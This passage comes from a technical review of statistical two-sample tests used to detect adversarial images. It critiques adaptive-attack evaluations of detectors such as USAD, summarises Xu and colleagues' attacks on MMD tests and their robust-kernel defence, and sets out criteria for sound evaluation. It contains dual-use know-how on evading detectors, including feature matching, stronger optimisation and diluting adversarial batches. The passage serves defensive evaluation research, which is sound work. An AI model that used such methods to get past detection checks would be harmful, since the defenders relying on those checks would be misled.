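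However, the attack in the VD row targeted VD and the attack in the USAD row targeted USAD, so the table doesn't show how USAD would perform on the images that evaded VD. On those images VD would add little evidence, and PCD detected only 48.6% of batches of ten even when the attacker ignored it. USAD's power might therefore be well below 81.8%. Since an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, the test's power against such an attacker is its lowest power across the available attacks.

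The results table also has no row for SAMMD, so the experiment can't show whether the new statistics withstand adaptive attacks better than the older test does.

Unlike Kaya and colleagues' attack, this one didn't match the features at every layer. That is reasonable against USAD, which uses only the layer before the output, so an attacker doesn't need to match the features at the others. Kaya and colleagues' attack would probably reduce VD as well, since two sets of features with the same distribution have the same spread. PCD could still detect a difference, because two images with identical features can respond differently to noise. But the noise test's poor results suggest that matching every layer might reduce PCD's power too.

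A bigger concern is that Zhou and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for only five steps, each a fifth of the perturbation budget. An attack must take all five steps in the same direction to reach the edge of the budget, so it has little opportunity to correct a bad start. Kaya and colleagues used 200. An attack on PCD may need even more steps, because its gradients depend on the classifier's response to random noise, which makes them less precise.

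The objective used by Zhou and colleagues also has a weakness. It maximises the loss for the correct class, which has no upper limit, so the attack keeps pushing images further into the wrong class after they have fooled the classifier. This may make them easier to detect. Kaya and colleagues instead minimised the loss for a chosen wrong class, which approaches zero once the classifier is confident in that class, so the optimisation can then focus on evading the test. The formula published by Zhou and colleagues also has no weight like γ to balance fooling the classifier against evading the test.

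The results table gives the test power but not the attack success rate. Zhou and colleagues tested only images that had fooled the classifier, so the power figures do apply to successful attacks. But the table doesn't show how many images failed to fool the classifier when the attacker also tried to evade USAD. If half of them had failed, that would be an important point in USAD's favour.

In the five-step experiment, USAD detected every batch of 50. Against the adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack, which used a stronger optimiser and ran for 200 steps, USAD's power at that batch size was 44.8% and PCD's was 41.5%.

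The adaptive attack may have caused this apparently large loss of power mainly because it made much smaller changes to the images. Their average L2 length was 0.072, while a change of 4/255 to every colour value has a length of 0.87. USAD had detected only 52.8% of batches from an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack with a budget of 1/255, which allows changes up to three times as long as 0.072. Running the adaptive attack without the evasion term would have shown whether the small changes were the main reason.

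### Attacks on two-sample tests in general

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, studied a simpler problem with no classifier to fool. Given two sets of data from different distributions, an attacker slightly alters one so that a test no longer detects the difference. In their CIFAR-10 example, one set contains photographs of cats and the other photographs of dogs. The altered dogs still look like dogs, but the tests fail to detect the difference between the two sets.

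The attack minimises an estimate of *J*, the ratio that testers maximise when they tune a kernel:

$$\min_{\tilde Y}\;\hat J(X,\tilde Y;k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\tilde y_j-y_j\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } j$$

Here *X* is the unaltered set, *Y* is the other set before the attack, and Ỹ is *Y* after it. To fool several tests at once, Xu and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the tests' criteria.

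Their theory concerns how far a small change to the data can move the statistic. Suppose that a kernel value k(x, y) changes by at most *L* times the total distance that *x* and *y* move. Changing each of an input's *d* values by at most ε moves it by at most ε√d. Adding up the effects on the terms of the squared MMD then gives

$$\big\lvert\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2(X,\tilde Y)-\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2(X,Y)\big\rvert\;\le\;4L\varepsilon\sqrt d$$

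Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the test's power that falls as the attacker's budget, the number of input dimensions or the sharpness of the kernel's response increases. An attacker may therefore be able to reduce the power further in these cases, but the bound doesn't prove that the power itself falls.

Their published bounds also imply that the attack's effect on the MMD shrinks to zero as the samples grow. This can't be true of every attack, because an attacker who gives the adversarial inputs the same distribution as clean ones removes the difference that the test measures, however large the samples are. The simpler bound above avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on the sample size.

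The experiments provide stronger evidence. Each cell in the table gives a test's power before and after the attack. Each test used 5,000 samples for the Higgs data, which are measurements from particle physics, and 500 for the image data. The attack budgets were 0.05 for the digits and the Higgs data, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Higgs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 100% → 9% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 3% |
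| MMD with a tuned Gaussian kernel | 90% → 10% | 100% → 28% | 100% → 0.2% |
| Classifier test | 100% → 0.3% | 100% → 11% | 97% → 7% |
| Alarm if any of six tests rejects | 100% → 21% | 100% → 43% | 100% → 42% |
| MMD with a robust deep kernel | 100% → 98% | 100% → 91% | 53% → 23% |

Running six tests together helped, but they still missed more than half of the attacks on these three datasets. The combined figures may also be too favourable, because Xu and colleagues' definition does not correct for running six tests. With each test at α = 0.05, the overall false-alarm rate could be as high as 30%.

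The last row shows their defence, which trains a deep kernel on attacked data:

$$\max_{k}\;\min_{\tilde Y}\;\hat J(X,\tilde Y;k)$$

In each round, the tester alters the training data to make the current kernel fail, then adjusts the kernel to separate the altered data. Adversarial training trains classifiers in the same way. On both image datasets, the method restored almost all of the lost power without reducing power on unattacked data.

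On other data, the robust kernel made the test less powerful when there was no attack. For Higgs, its power was 53%, compared with 100% for the ordinary deep kernel. On an artificial mixture of normal distributions, its power was 61% without an attack and 0% with one, compared with 100% and 26% for the ordinary deep kernel. Xu and colleagues suggest that the attacked training samples may have overlapped too much with the other distribution for the kernel to learn from them, and that more training data might help.

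The results for images may also overstate how well the robust kernel resists attack. The attack in the last row targeted seven tests at once, and an attack on the robust kernel alone might succeed more often. The training and the attack also used the same perturbation budget, and a real attacker might use a larger one.

To train such a kernel to detect adversarial inputs, a defender would need examples of attacks, which ordinary two-sample tests don't require. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), which presented the attack that defeated the noise test, also tried a similar approach with a single-input detector. It trained the detector repeatedly on new versions of that attack, but the detector didn't become robust.

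### What an adequate adaptive evaluation includes

Evaluations need to report the test's power and the attack's success rate together, for several weightings of the attacker's two aims, fooling the classifier and evading the test. A test may detect every batch only because the attacker put too little weight on evasion, and one that seems to fail may still have halved the attacker's successes. Kaya and colleagues' figures for different values of γ show this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues' single success rate of 61.34% doesn't.

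The attack has to cover everything the detector uses. If the detector tests several layers, the attack should target all of them together. If it combines several statistics, the evaluator should attack each one separately and also the combination, then run the full detector on every resulting set of images. If the defender retunes the kernel on each batch, the evaluation should include that step, but retuning may not stop an attacker who matches the features.

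An evaluator also needs evidence that the optimisation worked. The evaluator can keep adding steps until the test's power stops falling, and repeat the attack from different starting points. They can also increase the perturbation budget until the attacker could replace every image with a real photograph of a different class. A batch of such photographs, with the classes in their normal proportions, is a clean batch, so a valid test would flag it no more than 5% of the time at α = 0.05. If the attack still can't evade the test at that budget, the attack is flawed.

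Xu and colleagues' theory predicts that tests become more vulnerable as the number of dimensions grows, but in one of their experiments the power under attack stopped falling beyond 15 dimensions and even rose. They attribute this to badly chosen weights in their attack. Without the theory's prediction, they could have concluded that the test was robust when the attack was weak.

Every adaptive attack needs to be compared with a control attack that makes changes of the same size but doesn't try to evade the test. Without that control, we can't tell the effect of evasion from the effect of making smaller changes, which was the problem with the 200-step attack on USAD.

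The batch size, the size of the reference set and the adversarial fraction all affect the result, so the evaluation should vary them. Kaya and colleagues filled every batch with adversarial images, but an attacker can also dilute them with clean ones. If optimisation reduces the squared MMD to a tenth and the attacker then makes only a fifth of the batch adversarial, the squared MMD falls to 1/250 of its original value.

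The evaluation should cover attackers with different levels of access. An attacker with the network's weights is the strictest test, and any claim that a detector is secure against informed attackers depends on that result. But many providers keep their weights private, and for them the transfer experiments are closer to the threat they face. With batches of 100, the detection rate for Kaya and colleagues' attack on a ResNet-50 rose from 3% to 84% when the attacker had to use a different copy of the network.
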